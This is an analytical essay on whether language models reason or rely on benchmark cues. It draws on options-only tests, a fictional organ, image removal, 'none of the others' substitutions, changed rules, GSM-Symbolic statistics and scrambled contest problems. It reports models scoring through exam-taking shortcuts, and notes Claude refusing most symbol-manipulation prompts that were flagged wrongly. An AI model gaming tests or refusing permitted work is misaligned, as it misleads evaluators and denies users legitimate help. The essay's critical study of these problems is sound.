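Researchers can test how much the answer options reveal by showing a model the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models of the time, including Meta's LLaMA-2 70B. They used MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday description). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.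 LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the answer away.

To find out why, the researchers first tested for memorisation. They gave the models the question with four identical copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy stayed near the baseline. Next they showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. If a model accepted two options and one was right, it got half a mark, the expected score from guessing between them. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so part of the information came from comparing the options.

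Some of the models' successes without the question look like reasoning about what the question was. When Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as with the options alone. Given the options glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle and apple core, Mixtral guessed that the question was which is most likely to be biodegradable, and chose the apple core. The real question was which would decay fastest. Among 43 cases where LLaMA-2 had picked the right option and its invented question made sense, the invented question matched the real one 42% of the time. Balepur and colleagues call this an impressive reasoning strategy but say it cannot fully explain the scores. They still recommend that benchmark makers report how well models do without the questions.

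Newer models can do this too. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 models. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right from the options alone. Without the question, writing out a chain of thought improved accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer chains added little. Written reasoning helped much more often when the question was present, so it seems mostly to help models use the question. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, a few models scored almost as well without the question as with it when they had to answer immediately, but the gap widened when they could reason first.

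The researchers also read 180 of the chains of thought. Some contained obvious shortcuts, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, a model recalled facts about the options, ruled out impossible ones or tried to reconstruct the question. On ARC, reconstructed questions matched the real ones 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Leaked questions could explain some of these matches, although none was word for word.

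One shortcut was easy to fix. One question was which of four objects would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

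Chandak and colleagues measured the cues more systematically. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick right answers from the options alone, then tested it on options it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, where guessing gives about 10%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 19% and 34%. MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options were meant to make guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, apparently in a way the small model could recognise.

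This shows that the cues exist, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary models rely on them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on the MMLU-Pro options, well below 41%. And a model that can exploit a cue when it sees only the options may ignore it when it can also read the question.

Language models can answer some medical exam questions without the patient's history, even though the questions often describe a patient at length and the options may be four similar drugs. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) removed the entire history and tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which still typically got 40–50% right. After correcting for guessing, that is 20–33% of the answers, which is far too little to explain scores around 90% but enough to give a weak model a respectable score.

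### An organ that does not exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) went further by testing models on an organ that doesn't exist. A physician invented the organ, the Glianorex, with its own anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote questions on it. They produced 488 questions in all and translated them into French. The tested models averaged 63.8% without ever seeing the textbooks. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions each got 27%, about what guessing would give.

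No model could have remembered facts about the Glianorex. Griot and colleagues attribute the 63.8% score largely to pattern recognition and test-taking skill. In a follow-up with DeepSeek-V3, they found evidence of this in the model's chains of thought. In one, the model wrote that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic", and in another it chose option D because that option looked the most "constructed".

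The other possibility is that the questions contained enough information to work out the answer. One of them describes a night-shift worker with severe mood swings who gets little exercise, eats processed food and drinks. The right option combines a nutritional supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, a "circadian alignment strategy" and stress management. Anyone who knows how doctors treat real patients can see that it addresses every problem in the description. It is also the longest of the four options, so a model could choose it for its thoroughness without thinking about the patient. (Length alone was probably not the cue, since DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant preference for longer options.)

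Removing the questions helps separate the two explanations. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the question and 46.5% with only the options. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 60% and 29%, so the model could get about half of its apparent knowledge from the options alone. The other half depended on the question, either through inference or through simpler links, such as a word shared by the question and the right option. Asking for a chain of thought raised the score only to 70.3%, which is some evidence against long inferences.

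One comparison favours the test-taking explanation. Meerkat is a small model made by training Mistral-7B further on medical multiple-choice questions. On the two sets of English Glianorex questions, it beat Mistral-7B by 7 and 3 percentage points. It could have learned from its extra training how medical exam questions usually work, but nothing about the organ. On the two French sets, it did no better than Mistral-7B on one and worse on the other.

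The physicians' 27% is harder to interpret. They told the researchers that many questions depended on recalling made-up terms and that they had resorted to guessing. If the wording gave the answers away, two doctors who looked hard for clues should have beaten chance. Perhaps they saw no point in looking. Or perhaps the clues were regularities in machine-written text that other models detect and people do not. If so, MedQA would contain fewer of them, because people wrote its questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, so at least it did not benefit from recognising its own style.

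### Images that the model never saw

Some medical benchmarks pair a question with a scan or photograph, so researchers can also test models with the image removed. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with questions from two medical journals. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA.

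If the text describes the patient's symptoms and test results in detail, a good doctor might not need the photograph either. In that case the fault is in the benchmark, which is meant to test image reading but mostly tests text. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many simply ask for the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Without the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same as GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer, which was the sensible response.

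The researchers then replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily, to 20.0% when all four were replaced. The right answer was still among the options, so GPT-5 had not been choosing it just because it was a common diagnosis. It must have been using the combination of options, either because the original wrong options resemble the right answer or because it had memorized the whole set from the web. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, since it could easily rule out diagnoses unrelated to the picture.

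In a stricter test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct, so a model that reads the image should change its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Even so, 51.7% is too high for a model that ignores the images, which would keep giving the old answers and score close to zero.

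A later study, *MIRAGE* (2026), found that for every model and benchmark tested, frontier models' accuracy without any images exceeded the extra accuracy they gained from seeing them. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because accuracy without images includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and everything a competent reader could learn from the text. A second result is harder to explain by guessing or competent reading. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers without their images, beat both the frontier models and human radiologists on a set of chest X-ray questions that it had not seen in training. Since it could not see the X-rays, it must have learned how the benchmark's questions tend to match its answers.

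### Taking the options away

If the answer options help models this much, scores should fall when models have to answer in their own words. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on 162 patient cases from MMLU-Pro, first with up to ten options and then with none. Without options, the models had to name a diagnosis and list alternatives, and clinicians compared the diagnosis with the official answer. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 86.4% to 80.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.7% to 88.9%.

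DeepSeek R1 lost nine cases and Gemini 3 Pro lost three, and guessing explains part of both drops. With ten options, correcting for guessing lowers DeepSeek R1's score from 86.4% to 84.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90.7% to 89.7%. That leaves a difference of four points for DeepSeek R1 and less than one for Gemini 3 Pro. But both models ran through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and their answers came with links to references. If the models could search the web, they may have had help in both formats.

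*From Small to Large* (2026), a much larger comparison, found a very different result. Average accuracy on 2,576 medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models could not see the options. Guessing among four options accounts for about 6 points of that 31-point drop. Many of the models were small, but accuracy also fell sharply for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without options.

The questions probably explain part of the disagreement. Many exam questions have no single answer once the options are gone. "Which of the following is a risk factor for stroke?" has dozens of answers, and a grader who expects "smoking" may mark "high blood pressure" wrong. Chandak and colleagues asked people to keep only the questions from GPQA Diamond (GPQA's hardest subset) and MMLU-Pro that were specific enough to answer without options, and they removed more than half. Cocchieri and colleagues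 also removed unsuitable questions, rewrote the rest, and used a second model to credit valid answers that matched no option. The large models they tested lost only about 4 or 5 points without options. GPT-5-mini, for instance, fell from roughly 90% to 86%. Small models often scored higher when they answered in their own words than when they chose from options.

The options seem to add a few points to a strong model's score when it has to diagnose a textbook case. They can add more on harder science. On the GPQA Diamond questions that survived the filter, Chandak and colleagues saw scores fall by over 20 points without the options, and the best model they tested got about 60%. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, for people as well, and a solver can use real knowledge to rule out the alternatives, so the falls don't mean that the models had been exploiting superficial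 cues.

The order of the options matters less than it used to. Earlier researchers found that models sometimes changed their answer when the options moved. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a test of four newer models on 100 MedQA questions, before and after shuffling the options. Claude Opus 4.8 got 92 right both times, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 96 both times, and GPT-5.5 went from 94 to 98. A test of this size could miss a small effect, but it rules out heavy reliance on the position of the answer.

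### "None of the other answers"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposed removing the familiar answer from multiple-choice questions and putting "None of the other answers" in its place, which then becomes the correct option. A model can no longer pick the correct option by associating its words with those in the question, so it has to reject every other option.

They applied this to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the Spanish exams. These losses are relative, so the fall of OpenAI's o3-mini from 89% to 65% on the English MMLU questions counts as 27%. The researchers took the larger loss on the public questions as a sign of contamination. Their follow-up, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido,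 Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), covers 16 models, whose losses ranged from 10% to 93%. Recent models trained for reasoning lost much less than the others, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its loss.

Two results from the 2025 experiments are reasons for caution about what the test measures. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, far below the roughly 25% it could have got by guessing. A model can only score that low if it systematically avoids the new option. Llama-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, fell from 40% to 29%. That relative loss of 27.5% is almost the same as o3-mini's, although the two models clearly don't reason equally well.

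The best-known medical version is by Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They altered 100 MedQA questions in the same way and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct. Six models answered both versions of each question, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
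|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the table in the published article. The article's text gives the same falls but assigns the middle three to different models, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses 33.8 points and GPT-4o only 26.5. The table is the safer source because its counts of right answers match the falls it lists. The endpoints of the confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests that someone calculated them from 74 questions instead of 68. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern, but DeepSeek-R1's fall amounts to six questions, so its exact size means little.

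Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They conclude that the falls point to pattern matching. But although the medicine is the same, the task is not. Let $s_i$ be how plausible a solver finds option $i$. In an ordinary question the solver only has to choose the option with the largest $s_i$. In the altered question, "none" is the right choice only if

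$$s_i < \tau \quad \text{for every remaining option } i,$$

where $\tau$ is the level below which an answer counts as wrong. Medical exams usually ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step, and such a question gives no value for $\tau$. If the best treatment is missing from the list, a reasonable doctor may well choose the second best. The clinician's check should have removed the worst cases, but it cannot make the threshold obvious to a model.

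Small errors in judging individual options can also lower the score. Suppose a solver judges each wrong option correctly with probability $r$, and its mistakes are independent. It will reject all three with probability $r^3$. At $r = 0.95$ that is 86%, close to what DeepSeek-R1 scored. A solver that reasons well but is wrong about one option in twenty would therefore lose several points without matching any patterns. In the original version the same mistake often does no harm, because the right answer is among the options and looks even better than the wrong one. Chandak and colleagues make the related point that a "none of the above" option forces a model to judge each choice separately, which is harder than telling the right one from the rest.

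The larger drops look worse under the same arithmetic. To score 43% on the altered questions, Llama-3.3-70B would have to accept any given wrong option about a quarter of the time. Either it was poor at recognising wrong answers, or it tended to avoid choosing "none".

There is good evidence that models avoid "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that this option often appears in exams but is seldom correct, so a model that has learned this will avoid it. Cocchieri and colleagues tested a similar change without showing models the questions. Given only three MedQA options and "None of the provided options", GPT-5-mini chose the last 3.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 14.5%. Since the models had no question to answer, their avoidance had nothing to do with the medicine. It is a learned association, as the critics suspected, but it concerns exams, and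 a model could have it and still reason well about patients. A simple control would be to replace a wrong option with "none" and see how often models choose it.

The study also had no human comparison. Doctors have taken many exams in which "none of the above" was a decoy, and they would face the same problem with the threshold, so they would probably lose some points too. Until doctors take both versions, no one can say whether DeepSeek-R1's 8.8-point loss is larger than a person's would be.

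The test still measures something useful, because a doctor who consults a model may have a list of possible diagnoses that are all wrong, and needs the model to say so. Newer models often fail at this too. When Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options" and left the question in place, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from roughly 90% to 64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from roughly 89% to 55%. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), replacing the right answer lowered accuracy in 21 of 23 configurations, and Google's Gemma 4 31B lost 16.4 points.

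### Options for declining to answer

If models avoid "None of the Above" only because it is seldom right in exams, they might respond differently to other ways of declining. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, on an Indian medical entrance exam and on difficult real cases from JAMA. They replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2, the leading model at the time, chose "None of the Above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%. GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" 30% of the time.

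Guo and colleagues treat the three phrases as equivalent because each avoids a wrong diagnosis, and they infer that models become less willing to decline as the phrase sounds less authoritative. But the phrases mean different things. A solver who has ruled out every option knows that none is correct, so "I don't know" would be an odd answer. A solver who thinks one option is probably right has good reason to choose it, since admitting ignorance rarely earns marks on an exam.

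They also report that the rate of declining fell faster than accuracy as they added wrong options, three to four times as fast for GPT-5.2. They interpret this as a lack of caution, but the $r^k$ arithmetic predicts some difference of this kind, because each added wrong option is one more for the solver to reject.

The models' errors were harder to excuse when the options included both "None of the Above" and "I don't know". Models were told to pick "None of the Above" if they could confidently rule out all the other answers and "I don't know" if they were unsure. Averaged over the 17 models, "I don't know" made up 5% to 9% of choices, depending on the benchmark, while wrong answers made up 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. For several models, including GPT-5.2 on some benchmarks, adding that option led to more wrong answers.

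Chain-of-thought prompting increased the average rate of choosing "None of the Above" by 8.5 points on the Indian exam, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. Surprisingly, it also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ordinary questions by 10 to 13 points, though this may be specific to the version or prompts used. Guo and colleagues suspect that models are reluctant to choose "None of the Above" because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people find helpful. They did not test this explanation by comparing the same models before and after that training.

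## Do models still answer correctly when wording, numbers or rules change?

Replacing the right option with "None of the other answers" also makes a question harder, so a lower score has more than one explanation. Any perturbation test can have this problem. For a fall in accuracy to show that the model relied on something the change removed, the new question must be no harder than the old one and have exactly one right answer, and the fall must be larger than chance would produce.

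Testers can easily break these conditions by accident. If a tester changes the rate constant in the stirred-tank question from 0.2 to 0.37 per minute, the answer becomes 8/0.074, or about 108 litres, and a model that sets up the problem correctly may still get the division wrong. If the tester asks for a conversion of 100%, the formula divides by zero, because no stirred tank of finite size can use up all the substance. A script that picks numbers at random could produce many questions like these.

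Changes of wording can also make a question harder. A medical question about Tylenol has the same answer if it uses the drug's generic name, acetaminophen, and a doctor who knows both names should do equally well on both versions. A model that fails on a rare brand name may not know which drug it refers to, and the tester can check for this by first asking what the drug is.

### How large a drop has to be

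The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and it answers $n$ questions, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between the score and $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 30-question test has a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference between its scores on two separate 30-question tests has a standard error of 7.7 points, so the model could easily score 93% on one and 83% on the other without being any worse at the second.

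A perturbation test can do better because it uses the same questions twice, and only the questions whose result changes carry information. Say that $b$ questions go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right. The drop is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, the model loses 10 points, give or take 7.2. If the change made no difference, each of those five questions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 37.5% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold with none going the other way, at least six questions would have to go from right to wrong, a drop of 20 points.

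Testers often let a model try each question many times, which helps less than one might expect. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving question $i$ and it makes $k$ attempts at each, the squared standard error of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{k}\right],$$

where the bar means an average over the questions. More attempts shrink the second term, which comes from the model's own inconsistency. They do nothing about the first, which comes from having only 30 questions.

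### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of a task rather than the details of a question. They treat a task as a function $f_w$ that turns a question $x$ into an answer, where $w$ stands for the conditions that people normally take for granted. In ordinary arithmetic, $w$ includes counting in tens, and 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, each column carries at nine, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 carried, 2 + 6 + 1 does the same, and the sum is 100. A model that has learned column addition should get both sums right because the procedure is the same, but one that has only learned which digits usually follow "27 + 62" will get the second wrong.

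They designed 11 such tasks and tested four models from early 2023. For each task they added a comprehension check, a much simpler question that shows whether the model has understood the new rule. In base 9, for example, the model had to give the number that follows a given one. The table has some of GPT-4's results when it wrote out its steps.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
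|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging if a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | A different rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Judging if a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

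The chess result is worse than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 could say where the knights and bishops now stood, but it could hardly use that information.

It also did better with rules that are more common in text. Without written steps, it got 82.3% of the sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Base 9 is closer to ordinary base 10 than base 16 is, so how common a base is seems to have mattered more than how close it is to base 10. McCoy and colleagues had reported a related effect in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), where models' success at decoding text depended heavily on how probable the text was. Decoding a cipher takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words, so a model that only followed the steps would decode both equally well.

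But when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. These are far too few to cover every sum of two-digit numbers, so GPT-4 was not just reciting and must have had some general procedure for addition that the examples helped it to apply. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones.

Wu and colleagues discuss weaknesses in the comparison that could put the models at a disadvantage or help them. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may take the extra step of recalling it in the familiar key and then shifting it. But the models may have had some practice with base 9, because there are exercises on the web. The researchers suspect that people would cope with the new rules given enough time, but they did not test any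 people. Someone used to adding in base 10 would probably also make mistakes in base 9, at least at first.

These results are for a model from March 2023, but small models still had the same trouble two years later. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with contrary-to-fact rules. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.2% on these problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones, while a model with 3 billion scored 36.0% and 64.2%. Their chains of thought followed memorised knowledge instead of the new rule. Frontier models are much larger and have had much more training, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would perform.

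### New numbers in old problems

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 problems from the school maths benchmark GSM8K into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers. They also set conditions to keep each answer a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 new versions of the same 100-question test. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

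| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

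Mirzadeh and colleagues conjectured from results like these that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data. The table hardly supports such a general claim, since with new names and numbers GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point and o1-mini's rose.

(The published results also seem to contain copying errors. Llama3-8B and its instruction-trained sibling scored 61% and 74% on the original problems, but have exactly the same score on the new ones, 74.6%, with exactly the same spread. Other pairs have the same problem, so the table above leaves them out.)

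Chance alone could explain how much Phi-3.5-mini's scores varied between versions of the test. Its best and worst scores were about 15 points apart, although only names and numbers had changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this variation part of their argument, saying that nobody would expect it of a pupil who understood the maths. But a pupil who gets 82% of questions right won't always get the same ones wrong. If Phi-3.5-mini had an independent 82% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Over 50 tests, its best and worst scores would be about 17 points apart.

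The dispute over the drop itself is about which test to use. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score and treated the original as exact. By that method, o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points looks far too large to be chance. Its 50 scores have a standard deviation of 1.82, so their average has a standard error of $1.82/\sqrt{50} = 0.26$ points, and the fall is almost 13 times as large. But the original score of 96% comes from a single set of 100 questions and has a standard error of about 2 points. When that error is included, the fall is only about 1.7 standard errors, which could well be chance.

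Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but say that extensive significance testing would add little to their main point. That is hard to agree with, because a conclusion about a consistent drop depends on the drop being real.

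Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. Fifty versions of one template are not 50 independent questions, because a model that finds one version hard will probably find the others hard too. They therefore modelled the chance $p$ of a right answer with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_i,$$

where $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_i$ is the difficulty of template $i$. The drop is real if $\beta_1$ is reliably below zero. To find out how reliable it was, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time drawing a fresh sample of templates.

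The drop was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Testing 20 models at the 5% level would flag about one by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all eight results. But Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, which breaks the condition about difficulty. When they added the size of the numbers to the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

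The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the calculations, so it seems to have understood the problems but been bad at arithmetic. Gemma-2B did better when prompted to list the known quantities first. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the failures of Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B except patterns learned in training.

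The other 12 models may also have been affected, because 100 templates are too few to detect a drop of two or three points. Of the 25 models in the original study, 21 did better on the original problems than on the typical new set, but the 25 results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same problems with the same larger numbers. The evidence suggests that some small models of 2024 relied partly on the familiar wording of GSM8K. The best models of the time showed little sign of this.

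### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more, and the drop can't be explained by the choice of statistical test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

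A pupil might make the same mistake, because school problems seldom mention irrelevant facts, but without human results nobody knows how many pupils would subtract the small kiwis. This explanation is less convincing for another problem, in which Liam buys school supplies at stated prices and has to work out what to pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The stated prices are today's and add up to $291, but the reasoning model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models often turned a word straight into an operation, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. This is association in the sense used here, and it is better evidence for their view than the results with changed numbers.

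The extra clauses, by contrast, are poor evidence because longer problems are harder for anyone. Even so, o1-preview did no worse on problems with two extra clauses than on the ordinary new versions.

Unfamiliar wording has had little effect on newer models' scores in school maths. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote questions in emotional language, and 13 of 14 open models did significantly worse on GSM8K and on school science questions. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 lost only 1–3%, which was not significant with 200 to 400 questions. Since all four lost a little, there may be a small real effect, but it would not matter for most purposes.

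### Scrambled contest problems

School maths is now too easy to reveal much about frontier models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and changed only how the text looked. They used 13 kinds of change, each reversible by a simple program, and kept the numbers, the logic and the answer the same. Some changes were mild, such as writing "not not prime" for "prime" or defining "most" to mean "least". Others reversed the order of the sentences, the words or the letters within each word, or mixed the problem with a second one, line by line, word by word or letter by letter. The most severe laid the text out on a grid, in zigzags or around the edge of a rectangle. The prompt explained the rule for every change except the double negatives, which need no explanation.

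GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The test has only 60 problems, so GPT-5.4's loss is about two problems and may not be a real effect. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% on average. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. On some of the letter-by-letter changes, Qwen3-30B solved none of the problems.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% for a different reason. It refused to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. Refusing is a serious fault in a product people want to use for such tasks, but it doesn't show whether Claude can do the maths. A test that reports only accuracy would have counted these refusals as wrong answers and placed Claude next to Nemotron-7B.

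The open-weight results need care too. To solve a scrambled problem, a model has to restore the text and then do the maths, so

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{restores the text}) \times P(\text{solves it} \mid \text{text restored}).$$

A low score can come from either factor. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The maths was the same both times, so Gemini must have lost those 34 points either while restoring the text or by running out of space afterwards, since answers longer than 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Splitting words into single letters also breaks up the tokens that language models normally work with. Golikov and colleagues infer that the open-weight models' reasoning is too closely fitted to standard text, but it would be safer to say this of their reading.

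In a further experiment, the researchers left the text of the problems unchanged but put several unrelated problems into one prompt and graded only the last answer. All the open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had just solved others. In some of them, 10% to 16.5% of attention (the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it writes the next one) still went to the finished problems. This may or may not have caused the errors. The models could solve many of these problems when given them one at a time, so a wrong answer at the end of a long prompt does not mean that a model lacks the method.

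### Right once or right every time

Perturbation tests usually report average accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a model that always solves the same 60% of the problems from one that solves every problem 60% of the time. The second model has a 97% chance ($1 - 0.4^4$) of solving any given problem at least once in four attempts, but only a 13% chance ($0.6^4$) of solving it all four times. Its correct answers suggest that it has a working method, but it is too unreliable to use unsupervised for tasks such as calculating drug doses.

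Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four closely related versions. Some questions involve images, as when the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, and others are pure text. In the strictest score, a family counts only if the model gets all 16 answers right, across four versions and four attempts at each.

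The five best of the 18 models got 96–98% of single attempts right and found the right answers for every family at least once in four attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families, the standard error of the top score is about 2 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

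If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right with probability $0.97^{16}$, or 61%. The leading models' strict scores were far higher, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. They seem to have particular weak spots and are very consistent elsewhere.

Most of those weak spots involve visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text, since a model that miscounts the mugs makes its mistake before it starts reasoning. The text questions include tasks that require manipulating symbols strictly by a rule and ignoring what they mean, which is close to what GPT-4 did so poorly on in 2023.

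The choice of questions makes the models look somewhat worse than they would on everyday easy questions. For a family of questions to be included, at least one of five earlier models had to get its first question wrong at least once in four attempts, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. Two of those five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, this selection may have given OpenAI's newer models a small advantage.

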